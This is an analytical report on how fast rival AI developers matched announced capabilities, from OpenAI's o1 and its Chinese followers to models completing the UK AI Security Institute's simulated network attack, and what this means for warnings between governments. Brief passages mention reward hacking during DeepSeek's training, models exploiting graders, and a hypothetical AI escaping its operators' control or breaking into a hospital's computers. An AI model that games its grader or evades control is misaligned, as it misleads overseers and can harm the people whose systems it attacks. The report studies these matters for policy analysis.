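# How fast rivals match announced AI capabilities, and what that implies for government warnings

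## What it means to match an announced capability

When an AI developer shows that its system can do something new, other developers often build systems that do about as well within months. The best-known recent case began with o1, a model that the American company OpenAI released in 2024. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI soon had models that came close to it. Some new capabilities are dangerous, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software, and a government that learns of one may want to warn a rival state. The warning might help the rival develop the same capability. How much it would help depends on why followers catch up so quickly. They may have copied the first developer, taken encouragement from its success, or been about to get there anyway, and a short gap between the two systems does not show which.

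### Developers, models and tests

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Few companies do, largely because compute, the computation used to train a model, is expensive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model of which developers reach a given level of performance first. A developer spends an amount of money *i* on compute. Hardware determines how many operations the money buys, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the same money buys more performance every year.

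Better chips and methods make any fixed level of performance cheaper, so developers with less money can reach it. They also give the biggest spenders more for their money, so those developers stay ahead and tend to find new capabilities first, unless performance reaches a limit. The price of a fixed level can fall steeply. For example, training a model to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. This economic model leaves out a good deal, above all the skilled engineers that large training runs need. Still, it gives a reason to expect followers to reach any fixed level eventually, even if they never hear of the leader's result, as long as they also get the better chips and methods.

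Judging whether a follower has caught up requires a common test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a developer matches a rival when its system performs about as well on the same benchmarks, by whatever method. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a number such as a model's error on test data, from capability, the problems the model can solve in the real world. On their account, performance rises continuously while capabilities may appear abruptly, and a benchmark may capture either one depending on its design. Two models can therefore tie on a benchmark but differ in how much they help someone break into a computer network. For a government worried about a dangerous capability, the benchmark gap is only a proxy for the gap in that capability.

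Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, which can number in the hundreds of billions. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many developers instead keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Releasing the weights lets others use the model without paying to train one, and the developer cannot undo the release.

A reasoning model is a language model (a system that produces text) trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), DeepSeek distilled R1 by using its reasoning to fine-tune smaller models. A company can also try to distill a competitor's model by sending it questions and collecting the answers. Because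 distillation needs an existing teacher, developers cannot use it directly to surpass the best model available. It can help explain how a follower nearly caught up, but it does not explain well how one overtook the leader.

### What an announcement can pass on

A capability announcement is a developer's public statement or release showing that its AI system can do something that nobody had publicly shown a system to do. People often talk as if the news either "gives away the secret" or doesn't, but a follower may learn several different things from it:

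- That the result is possible. This is existence knowledge: knowing that someone has achieved a result, without knowing how. A team whose own attempts have failed now has reason to blame its attempts and not the goal.
- Roughly how the developer did it. The developer may publish a full technical paper or let slip one sentence about the general approach.
- That it is worth pursuing. Plenty of things are possible and useless. A successful product, or a jump on a benchmark that people care about, tells a research director where to put next year's money.
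- Outputs that a follower can use for training. These come with access to the system, so a developer that announces a model and keeps it in-house passes on none beyond the samples it prints.
- Artefacts, meaning things such as code, datasets or the weights themselves.

Which information most helps a rival match a capability depends on how advanced the rival already is. The most detailed evidence comes from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI published in May 2020. Ben Cottier studied it and eight similar models in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 research project for Rethink Priorities. Google and its sister company DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model. They seemed to lack the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and that making language models bigger brought such predictable gains.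 Published code and similar artefacts mainly helped groups further back, such as Meta's AI researchers and the volunteer collective EleutherAI. Cottier had little direct information from inside most of the projects, so this is his informed interpretation of the cases. He also ranked the things a developer might publish by the harm that publishing them could do, and he placed algorithmic insights above training data and trained models.

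In a short message, a government could tell a rival that a result is possible. The message would also imply that the result is worth having, since states do not usually send warnings about trivial things. The sender could include a rough account of the method, which is sometimes most of what a strong follower needs. For example, "make the model much bigger and train it on much more text" is a fair summary of what Google and DeepMind were missing in 2020. A short message could not include code, weights, or a useful quantity of training outputs.

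Even as evidence that a result is possible, a warning is weaker than a public release. Anyone can test a released model, but the recipient of a warning has to decide whether to believe it, and may suspect a bluff or an attempt to slow its own programme.

### Four routes by which a capability spreads

Cottier sorted his cases by how each developer obtained its model. In open publication, the original developers make the model public or allow someone else to. In replication, another developer trains a new model from scratch with the same architecture, and it scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. The only successful replication he found was OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3 and published in May 2022. It scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, just inside a threshold that he calls somewhat arbitrary.

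That definition is too strict for recent models, whose developers often keep the architecture secret. A looser and more useful definition of replication is any deliberate attempt to rebuild a particular system or reproduce its result.

The other two routes don't involve copying a particular system. Incremental research means making a relatively small change to an existing method and getting a comparable or better result. Multiple discovery means that two groups reach the same idea independently, perhaps because both read the same earlier work. Incremental research was the usual route to a model of GPT-3's kind. Rethink Priorities counted nine such models before OPT-175B, none of them with widely available weights. A company that can afford to train a model at that scale would generally rather have a better or different model than a duplicate.

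Multiple discovery belongs in a list of ways that a capability spreads, even though nothing spreads in that case, because anyone who attributes a follower's success to an announcement has to rule it out. This is hard because a group that had the idea on its own and a group that read the announcement and improved on it may publish very similar papers in the same month. A deliberate copy is easier to identify, since it resembles its original and its makers often call it a copy. Cottier left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have played a part in his cases. Distillation from a competitor's model is also hard to place in the list, since the follower takes something from the leader but need not copy its design.

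### Lag and speed-up

The lag is the calendar time between when the first system reaches a level of performance and when a follower's system does. The speed-up is how much earlier the follower reaches that level than it would have without the announcement. The two can be very different.

Suppose a developer spends $400 million on compute to reach some capability in month 0, and the cost of reaching it halves every five months. Ignoring training time, a rival with $100 million would reach it in month 10 without any announcement, because two halvings bring the cost down to its budget. Now suppose the leader announces its result, and the rival's directors, who had thought the project a gamble, raise the budget to $230 million. That is about what the capability costs by month 4, so the rival reaches it then. The lag is 4 months, and the speed-up from the announcement is 6 months.

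An outside observer sees only the 4-month lag. If the rival had planned to spend $230 million regardless of the announcement, the observer would have seen the same lag, but the speed-up would have been zero. A large speed-up can also come with a long lag. A poorer rival that arrives in month 24 instead of month 60 has gained three years from the announcement. The speed-up can be negative if a would-be competitor decides it can rent the leader's model and puts off building its own.

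No record shows when the follower would have matched the capability without the announcement, so measuring the speed-up means estimating that date. The estimate can draw on what the follower was working on before the news, trends in spending, or what the people involved say afterwards. Cottier attempted such an estimate for GPT-3.

The lag is hard to measure because a company may have a capability long before announcing it. DeepMind's answer to GPT-3 was a larger model called Gopher. The Gopher paper came out in December 2021, but its data sheet dates the model to December 2020. Counting from GPT-3's publication in May 2020, DeepMind was 19 months behind by the paper's date and 7 months behind by the model's. OpenAI also held GPT-3 for a while before publishing, so the starting point is uncertain too. The lag should be measured from when one system exists to when the other does, but outsiders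 can often measure only the time between announcements.

A capability may exist for some time before it is announced, which matters to a government in two ways. First, a rival that looks a year behind may already have the capability and be keeping quiet about it, so it would learn little from a warning except that the other side has it too. Second, the government may learn of a capability while it is still a company secret. A warning sent then would reach the rival before any public news, while one sent after the company's press release would mostly repeat it.

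### Warnings and accident reports

A capability warning is a government's message to another government that an AI system has reached, or may reach, a dangerous capability. Only a warning that a system has reached the capability gives the recipient existence knowledge. A warning that it may do so is a forecast, which the recipient's own experts may already have made.

An accident report differs from a capability warning in that it concerns an event, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control or damaging someone's network. It is meant to help the other side respond or to keep it from mistaking the event for an attack. A capability warning can be due when nothing has gone wrong. The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is for accident reports, at least as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it. The Straits Times' *US and China should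 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he spoke of a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. The two kinds of message can overlap, since a government that reports that an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers also discloses that an AI agent can do so.

If a government warns a rival state about an AI capability, how much would the rival learn that it did not already know, and how much sooner, if at all, would it have the capability itself?

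## Dated cases, from OpenAI's o1 to Claude Mythos Preview

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 and gave customers an early version, o1-preview. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives both models' scores on tests including the 2024 AIME, a hard exam that helps decide which American school pupils go on to the national mathematical olympiad. With one attempt per question, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 9.3%, o1-preview 44.6% and the full o1 74.4%.

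OpenAI did not release the full o1 to customers until December. OpenAI (2024) updated the model's system card, a report on its safety tests, on 5 December. Counting from that date instead of from September makes a follower's lag 84 days shorter, so the table gives both counts.

| Model | Developer | Date | Days after o1-preview | Days after the full o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k0-math | Moonshot AI | 16 November 2024 | 65 | earlier than o1 |
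| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | earlier than o1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 27 November 2024 | 76 | earlier than o1 |
| k1 | Moonshot AI | 16 December 2024 | 95 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 14 |
| Step Reasoner mini | StepFun | 16 January 2025 | 126 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 46 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 46 |

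The dates for QwQ and k1 come from coverage by the programmer Simon Willison and the Chinese business site TMTPost, so either model may have appeared slightly earlier. Every developer in the table except Google is Chinese. Google had far more computing power than the start-ups, yet four Chinese models came out before its own, perhaps only because Google was slower to release what it had.

For R1 and k1.5, September is a better starting point than December for measuring the lag. OpenAI published the full o1's scores on 12 September, so a system at that level existed by then, even though nobody outside the company could use it. The 46 days from December measure the gap between product releases.

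### The first followers caught up in mathematics

DeepSeek (2024) claimed "o1-preview-level performance" for R1-Lite-Preview on two tests, AIME and MATH, a set of competition problems. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, relays DeepSeek's results on six tests. The model beat o1-preview on AIME (52.5% against 44.6%), MATH (91.6% against 85.5%) and, narrowly, problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces (a rating of 1,450 against 1,428). It trailed on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), a coding test (LiveCodeBench) and a set of logic puzzles.

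DeepSeek reported the same AIME and MATH scores for o1-preview as OpenAI did, but a higher Codeforces rating than OpenAI's 1,258. A Codeforces rating depends on which contests the tester simulates and how many submissions the model may make, so ratings from two companies aren't directly comparable. The discrepancy did not favor DeepSeek, since OpenAI's lower figure would have made DeepSeek's lead over o1-preview look larger.

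Even a maths score depends on how much computation the developer uses during the test. R1-Lite-Preview scored 21% on AIME when it wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens (short chunks of text) per problem, and 66.7% when it wrote more than 100,000. Similarly, OpenAI's o1 scored 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. A rival that scored 74% would therefore match o1's one-attempt score but be 19 points short of its highest. The one-attempt score is the usual basis for comparison.

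Moonshot's k0-math came out four days before R1-Lite-Preview. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported from a company statement that k0-math beat o1-preview and o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on four sets of mathematics problems, three of them drawn from Chinese school and university entrance exams. On two harder sets, OMNI-MATH and AIME, k0-math reached 90% and 83% of the highest score. According to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, the results came from Moonshot's internal tests, and the highest scores were o1-mini's.

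If so, falling short on AIME was less of a failure than it sounds, because o1-mini did better on this exam than o1-preview. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), published later by Moonshot's Kimi Team, lists o1-mini at 63.6%. 83% of that is about 53%, which is above o1-preview's 44.6% and almost the same as R1-Lite-Preview's score. Two Chinese companies thus seem to have scored about the same on this exam within a week of each other.

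The third November model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called it "clearly inspired by" OpenAI's work on o1. That is an outsider's impression on the day, and it does not establish what the Qwen team was doing before September. DeepInfra's *QwQ-32B-Preview* (2024), a hosting company's description of the model, gives scores of 50.0% on AIME and 90.6% on a 500-problem version of MATH, both above o1-preview's. QwQ's 65.2% on GPQA was well below the 73.3% that o1-preview had scored on the Diamond questions. The Decoder, a technology news site, also listed faults that benchmarks tend to miss, including switching between languages, getting stuck in loops and trouble with common-sense tasks.

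In December Moonshot extended the approach to questions with pictures. TMTPost's *Kimi Launches Visual Thinking Model K1, Outperforms OpenAI O1 in Science Tests* (2024) relays the claim that Moonshot's k1 model beat o1 in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The article gives no scores, so it is weak evidence that k1 matched o1.

### R1 and k1.5 against the full o1

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025 and described its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Moonshot released k1.5 the same day and also claimed to match o1, but the two companies compared their models with different versions of o1. DeepSeek used one it calls o1-1217, named after the date 17 December. Moonshot's o1 figures for AIME and MATH are those OpenAI published in September, when the model was weaker at mathematics.

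Scores in the table are percentages, except for Codeforces, where the figure is the share of human competitors the model outperforms. A dash means the developer's main comparison has no figure.

| Test | o1, OpenAI's September figures | o1, December version | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (one attempt) | 74.4 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| MATH | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
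| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 | – |
| Codeforces (percentile) | 89 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | – | 48.9 | 49.2 | – |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | – | 61.7 | 53.3 | – |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | 47.0 | 30.1 | – |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 73.9 | – | – | 74.9 |
| MMMU (academic questions with images) | 78.2 | – | – | 70.0 |

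On AIME, k1.5 was 3.1 points ahead of the September o1 and 1.7 points behind the December version. R1 was 0.6 points ahead of the December version, which is about a tenth of one question on a 15-question AIME paper. Both models can fairly be described as level with o1 in mathematics, but not as ahead of it.

The two models did less well outside mathematics. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 measures for which DeepSeek had both scores. R1 trailed only slightly on Codeforces, but by 17 points on short factual questions and 8 points on editing code. DeepSeek's researchers attributed the code-editing result to a shortage of relevant training data and expected the next version to improve. The clearest weakness of k1.5 was MMMU, where it trailed o1 by 7 or 8 points, depending on whether one uses Moonshot's figure for o1 or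 OpenAI's. Its lead on MathVista shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.0 with OpenAI's figure.

LiveCodeBench is missing from the table because DeepSeek and Moonshot used problems from different periods. DeepSeek used problems from August 2024 to January 2025, on which R1 scored 65.9% and o1 63.4%. Moonshot used problems from December 2024 to February 2025, on which k1.5 scored 62.5% and o1 67.2%. Moonshot must have added those figures after k1.5's launch, since some of the problems are newer than the model.

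All these scores come from the followers or from OpenAI. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so DeepSeek's researchers took o1's scores from official reports instead of running both models under the same conditions. A developer that chooses its own settings and which tests to publicise has some room to make a gap look smaller.

Two of Alibaba's competitors also tested QwQ. DeepSeek's researchers exactly matched its launch scores on AIME and MATH, but they got 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with a launch score of 65.2% on GPQA, and 41.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 50.0% at launch. Moonshot got 40.6% on LiveCodeBench. Part of the difference may have innocent causes, since the newer coding questions could be harder and the launch description does not specify which GPQA questions the Qwen team used. Competitors also have no incentive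 to tune a rival's model carefully. Still, only QwQ's mathematics scores held up, which suggests trusting the AIME comparisons above more than the others.

Step Reasoner mini, from the start-up StepFun, came out four days before R1, but Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China’s o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced* (2025) compares it with o1-preview, o1-mini and QwQ, not with the full o1. Four months after OpenAI's announcement, two Chinese rivals were about level with the full o1 in mathematics, and at least one other was still at the level of o1-preview.

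By the time R1 reached the level OpenAI had shown 130 days earlier, OpenAI was well past it. In December 2024 OpenAI had presented results from o3, the successor to o1, though it had not yet released the model. Pandaily reports that o3 solved 71.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. R1 solved 49.2% a month later, which leaves little doubt that o3 was ahead. On AIME, Pandaily compares o3's 96.7% with 83.3% for o1, a figure OpenAI got by taking the most common of 64 answers. If o3's score was produced the same way, comparing it with R1's one-attempt score of 79.8% would exaggerate the gap.

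### A slow case: GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, in July 2024, about 16 months later. That lag is roughly four times R1's.

The Kimi Team's figures help show that Llama had reached GPT-4's level, because Llama 3.1 405B roughly kept up with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a later and generally stronger OpenAI model than GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama scored 88.6% and GPT-4o 87.2%. The two were within a point of each other on MATH, and Llama was behind on LiveCodeBench, 28.4% to 33.4%.

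Llama came out only about two months after that version of GPT-4o, however. The 16-month lag still stands, but it does not mean that Meta was 16 months behind OpenAI's best released model in July 2024. Good models bunch together just below 90% on a test like MMLU, so a leader can improve in ways that barely show in its score. Followers then appear to close a gap that may still be there.

Rivals knew that GPT-4 and o1 existed from the day OpenAI released each one, so that knowledge alone can't explain why they took so much longer to match GPT-4. The amount of work required is a more likely explanation. Meta had to train a very large model from scratch to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek made R1 by further training a large general model it already had. Pandaily draws the same contrast, noting that OpenAI went from o1 to o3 in three months, while each new generation of the older GPT models had taken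 a year or more. OpenAI had also described the general approach behind o1 but published very little about how it built GPT-4.

At least two differences between the cases remain: cheaper work and a better description of the method. One fast case and one slow case are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

### A dangerous capability: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

For a government deciding whether to warn a rival, lags in dangerous capabilities matter more than lags in school mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced models can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026 AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it too.

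This evidence has a big advantage over the scores for o1 and its followers because a public body with no model to sell gave both systems the same test. But with only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%. An earlier model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. So which model finishes first depends partly on luck, and the underlying ability may have emerged more gradually than the result suggests.

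The gap of about a month also depends on when each company let AISI test its model. A month is too short for a company to hear of a rival's result, plan a new model, train it and get it ready for testing, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before AISI's April result. Unless OpenAI had learned of Anthropic's progress much earlier, the short lag is evidence that the announcement did little to produce the match.

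Both companies are American and at the frontier. Their result shows that two leading developers can reach a dangerous capability at almost the same time, but it doesn't show how far behind a Chinese developer or an open-weight model would be. Overall benchmark scores would be a poor way to estimate that lag, since they are only a proxy for any particular dangerous capability.

### Why the famous cases are mostly fast ones

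A list of well-known cases is a biased sample of all announcements, because people remember rivals that caught up quickly, as DeepSeek did with R1, and are less likely to cite slow ones.

A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose developers announce 20 new capabilities. Rivals match five after 4 months, five after 12 months and five after 24 months, and have not yet matched the other five. Journalists write mainly about the first group, so averaging the famous cases gives a lag of 4 months. The average over all the matched cases is more than 13 months, and even that is too low for the whole set because it omits the five capabilities with the longest lags.

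Recent cases have this problem in an extreme form. AISI's result for Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, so by early October 2026 the longest lag anyone could have observed was about six months. If developers first match the model in 2028, it will count as a slow case, but nobody can count it yet. GPT-4's 16-month lag could be observed only because enough time had passed. Any list of capabilities announced in the last year and already matched will contain only short lags, whatever the typical lag is.

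The lag also depends on which follower is measured. In the o1 case it usually means the time to DeepSeek or Moonshot, the quickest of many developers. Suppose eight companies each have an independent 20% chance of matching a result within four months. The chance that at least one does is 83%, so the lag to the *first* follower can be short even when any particular follower is likely to be slow. A government that worries about the capability spreading anywhere should look at the fastest developer in the world. If it is thinking of warning one state, it needs to know about the fastest developer in that state, and whether the state's officials could use what that developer builds.

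Similarly, a company that publishes results on six benchmarks and leads on three will put those three in its headline. The first claims of parity with o1 were all about mathematics, where the followers were strongest, and the large gaps in factual knowledge and code editing appeared only in longer tables.

The eight models in the timeline are also closer to one case than eight for estimating how quickly developers match announcements in general. They all followed the same announcement, and their makers could read the same published research.

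### What the dates can show about cause

An announcement can only prompt work done after it, so the lag before a rival's release limits how much of the rival's work the announcement could have prompted. DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview appeared 69 days after OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek must have started any part of it that took longer than that to make, possibly including the underlying general model, by 12 September, when o1-preview came out. A short lag therefore suggests that the follower already had most of what it needed.

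The short lags don't show that the announcement made little difference to those followers. A developer that already has the staff, chips and base model can act on a hint at once, so we would expect a short lag even if the hint mattered a great deal. Google and DeepMind also had most of the ingredients for a model like GPT-3 in 2020, but on Cottier's account they seemed to lack the insight that it was worth building. Without o1, R1 might have come out a month later or two years later, and the table would be the same in either case.

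The bunching of the launch dates is suggestive but has the same weakness. Three followers launched within 11 days in November and three more within 4 days in January. A common trigger, such as o1, would produce that pattern. So would several companies building on the same published ideas, if the methods became good enough at about the same time. Companies also time their launches to compete for attention, which could bunch the dates regardless of when the models were ready.

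A test of the announcement's effect would compare announced capabilities with similar ones that developers kept secret. If rivals matched the secret ones just as quickly, announcements would matter little. But outsiders don't know about most secret capabilities, and they can date one only when its developer later reveals how long it had held the model, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

Evidence about what each follower was working on before the announcement would help more with this problem than further lag figures, which would not solve it. For R1 and k1.5, the evidence needed is what DeepSeek and Moonshot had tried by 11 September 2024.

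## What the followers of o1 say they used

DeepSeek and Moonshot have both described how they trained their reasoning models, but they gave few dates. What they had tried by 11 September 2024 must therefore partly be inferred from what they did later, what OpenAI had made public and what other researchers had already published. For comparison, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions began trying to rebuild o1 on the day OpenAI announced it, and they published a log of their attempts.

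### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI explained its general approach in a few sentences. It had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model's intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, can be very long. Its results improved with more of this training and with more time to reason about each question. OpenAI also published eight samples of the reasoning. In October it posted a talk in which three of its researchers described how the model learns to split problems into smaller steps and correct its own errors.

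The announcement did not explain how to do any of this. Outsiders did not know what problems OpenAI had trained on, how it scored the attempts, or whether a separate program searched through many possible solutions. Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers could not see the model's raw reasoning tokens. In *O1 Replication Journey*, the Shanghai team's first report, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) complained that they knew o1 existed and what OpenAI claimed for it, but not its implementation, its training data or even its complete outputs.

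### Which ideas were already in print

Most of the ingredients were public before September 2024. In 2022 researchers showed that language models do better on arithmetic and logic if the prompt contains worked steps, or just an instruction to think step by step. STaR, a method published the same year, has a model write out its reasoning on many problems, trains it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process, which is close to reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score. Other groups, including one at OpenAI, trained process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of just the final answer. In 2024 Snell and colleagues found that giving a model more computation while it answers can help as much as making the model much bigger.

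All of this work appears in the references of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the supplement to the version of DeepSeek's paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek had itself contributed to this work in February 2024, when its researchers published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm they later used for R1, and tried it on mathematics. This is the strongest dated evidence that DeepSeek was pursuing a similar approach before o1.

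Before o1, nobody had publicly shown that these methods could produce a very large improvement. *Kimi k1.5*, from Moonshot, states that "prior published work has not produced competitive results", and DeepSeek's researchers say that few studies had used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Both companies benefit from making the earlier literature look thin. Still, the improvement on AIME that OpenAI reported was far larger than any in that literature, and it showed that one combination of known ideas, reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, was worth a serious budget.

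### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek's researchers first built an experimental model, R1-Zero. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had so far only learned to predict text from web pages and books. Developers usually go on to fine-tune such a model, meaning that they continue training it on a chosen set of good answers. The DeepSeek team skipped that stage, suspecting that human examples would limit what the model could discover. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step went like this:

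1. The model received 32 questions with automatically checkable answers and wrote 16 answers to each, setting out its reasoning first.
2. A program checked each final answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did answers in the required format.
3. The program compared each answer with the others to the same question. The answer's score was *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*, where *r*ᵢ is its reward, *m* the average reward of the 16 answers and *s* their standard deviation.
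4. Training made answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely, within limits on how far one step could change the model.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 follow the format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. DeepSeek's base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and the researchers credit that training for its ability to produce plausible first attempts.

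After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above the 74.4% that OpenAI had published for o1 in September. Nobody had shown it how to reason. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to write "wait" and go back over its work. But it was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages:

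1. The researchers had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions, kept the correct and readable answers, and used another model and human checkers to rewrite them in a natural style. They then fine-tuned the base model on the results.
2. They ran reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. They had the new model answer many more questions and kept the correct answers, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. They mixed these with about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and fine-tuned again.
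4. They ran a second, shorter round of reinforcement learning, with extra reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. More than that encouraged reward hacking, where a model learns to please the grader without doing the task better.

*DeepSeek-R1* presents much of this as a way of making the model pleasant to use, but the later stages also made it more capable. R1-Zero solved 17% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, and the finished R1 solved 34%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, argues that the order of the stages also mattered, because DeepSeek could only use the less reliable reward models once the earlier stages had made the reasoning solid.

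Turning DeepSeek's base model into the reasoning model R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, about a twentieth of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The $294,000 presumably leaves out failed experiments.

Those experiments show how much OpenAI had left for others to work out. The DeepSeek team began with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no real progress on AIME and fell into repetition as their answers got longer. Models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved a lot. The team also tried process reward models, but found it hard to define a "step", harder to judge whether one was correct, and impossible to stop the model from exploiting the grader.

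DeepSeek then tried Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used to explore many continuations and concentrate on the promising ones. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the team could not train a model to judge unfinished answers reliably. If DeepSeek made these attempts after September 2024, it still needed a lot of trial and error after reading OpenAI's few sentences. If it made them earlier, it was already trying to build a reasoning model.

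### How Moonshot trained k1.5

Moonshot also started with a general model that it had pretrained and fine-tuned in the usual way. Unlike DeepSeek with R1-Zero, its researchers then assembled a small set of long worked solutions, containing plans, checks and changes of mind, and fine-tuned the model on them.

To choose questions for reinforcement learning, the team had a model answer each candidate ten times and used its success rate to measure difficulty. They removed multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, along with any question that a model could guess correctly within eight tries without reasoning, because the training might otherwise have rewarded lucky guesses.

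During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. As at DeepSeek, the training compared each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Answers kept getting longer, which improved scores but cost money, so the team later added a length term to the reward. Before weighting, a correct answer gained up to half a point for being the shortest in its group and lost up to half a point for being the longest, while a wrong answer could lose points for length but not gain them. The model could use up to 128,000 tokens of context, and its performance kept improving as that limit rose.

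Moonshot left out tree search, process reward models and value functions (models that estimate how promising a half-finished solution is). It argues that a separate search program is unnecessary because a model can be trained to search within one long answer, writing out each step, a judgement of that step and any move to another branch. It argues against value functions because they would penalize every wrong step. The model needs to practise making mistakes, noticing them and recovering, so Moonshot argues that it is better to grade only the final answer.

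Moonshot's researchers cite OpenAI's 2024 work when they introduce the idea of training a model's chain of thought by reinforcement learning. They credit OpenAI with the direction, but the citation does not show whether Moonshot was already pursuing it.

Moonshot and DeepSeek released their models on the same day with very similar recipes. Both graded mainly final answers, compared each answer with others to the same question, and used neither value functions nor tree search. Other readers of OpenAI's hint still pursued search. As late as December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, gave search and learning equal weight in its title, and the Shanghai team also started with tree search. The announcement may have persuaded Moonshot and DeepSeek to try reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, but they needed their own reasoning or experiments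 to decide to leave out tree search.

### The Shanghai team's attempt to rebuild o1

Qin and colleagues wanted to publicly document an attempt to replicate o1 so that other groups would waste less effort, though they did not expect to equal it. They first studied the eight samples of reasoning that OpenAI had published, which ranged from 510 tokens for a safety question to 18,751 for a mathematics problem. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked places where o1 reconsidered. The team concluded that it needed training data of the same kind, with the mistakes and corrections left in.

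They tried four ways of making it:

- building a tree of possible solution steps and searching it;
- letting a model choose at each point whether to continue, reflect or go back;
- having one model criticise another's reasoning;
- asking people to write down their whole thought process.

Most of the work went into building trees of reasoning steps. A model with 7 billion parameters, built on one of DeepSeek's earlier mathematics models, proposed several next steps at each point. With three options per step and ten steps, the last layer would contain 59,049 steps, so a second model had to prune the bad branches. Of the models the team tested, OpenAI's o1-mini was the best at judging steps. On one set of problems it scored 0.855 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, compared with 0.735 for the next best model.

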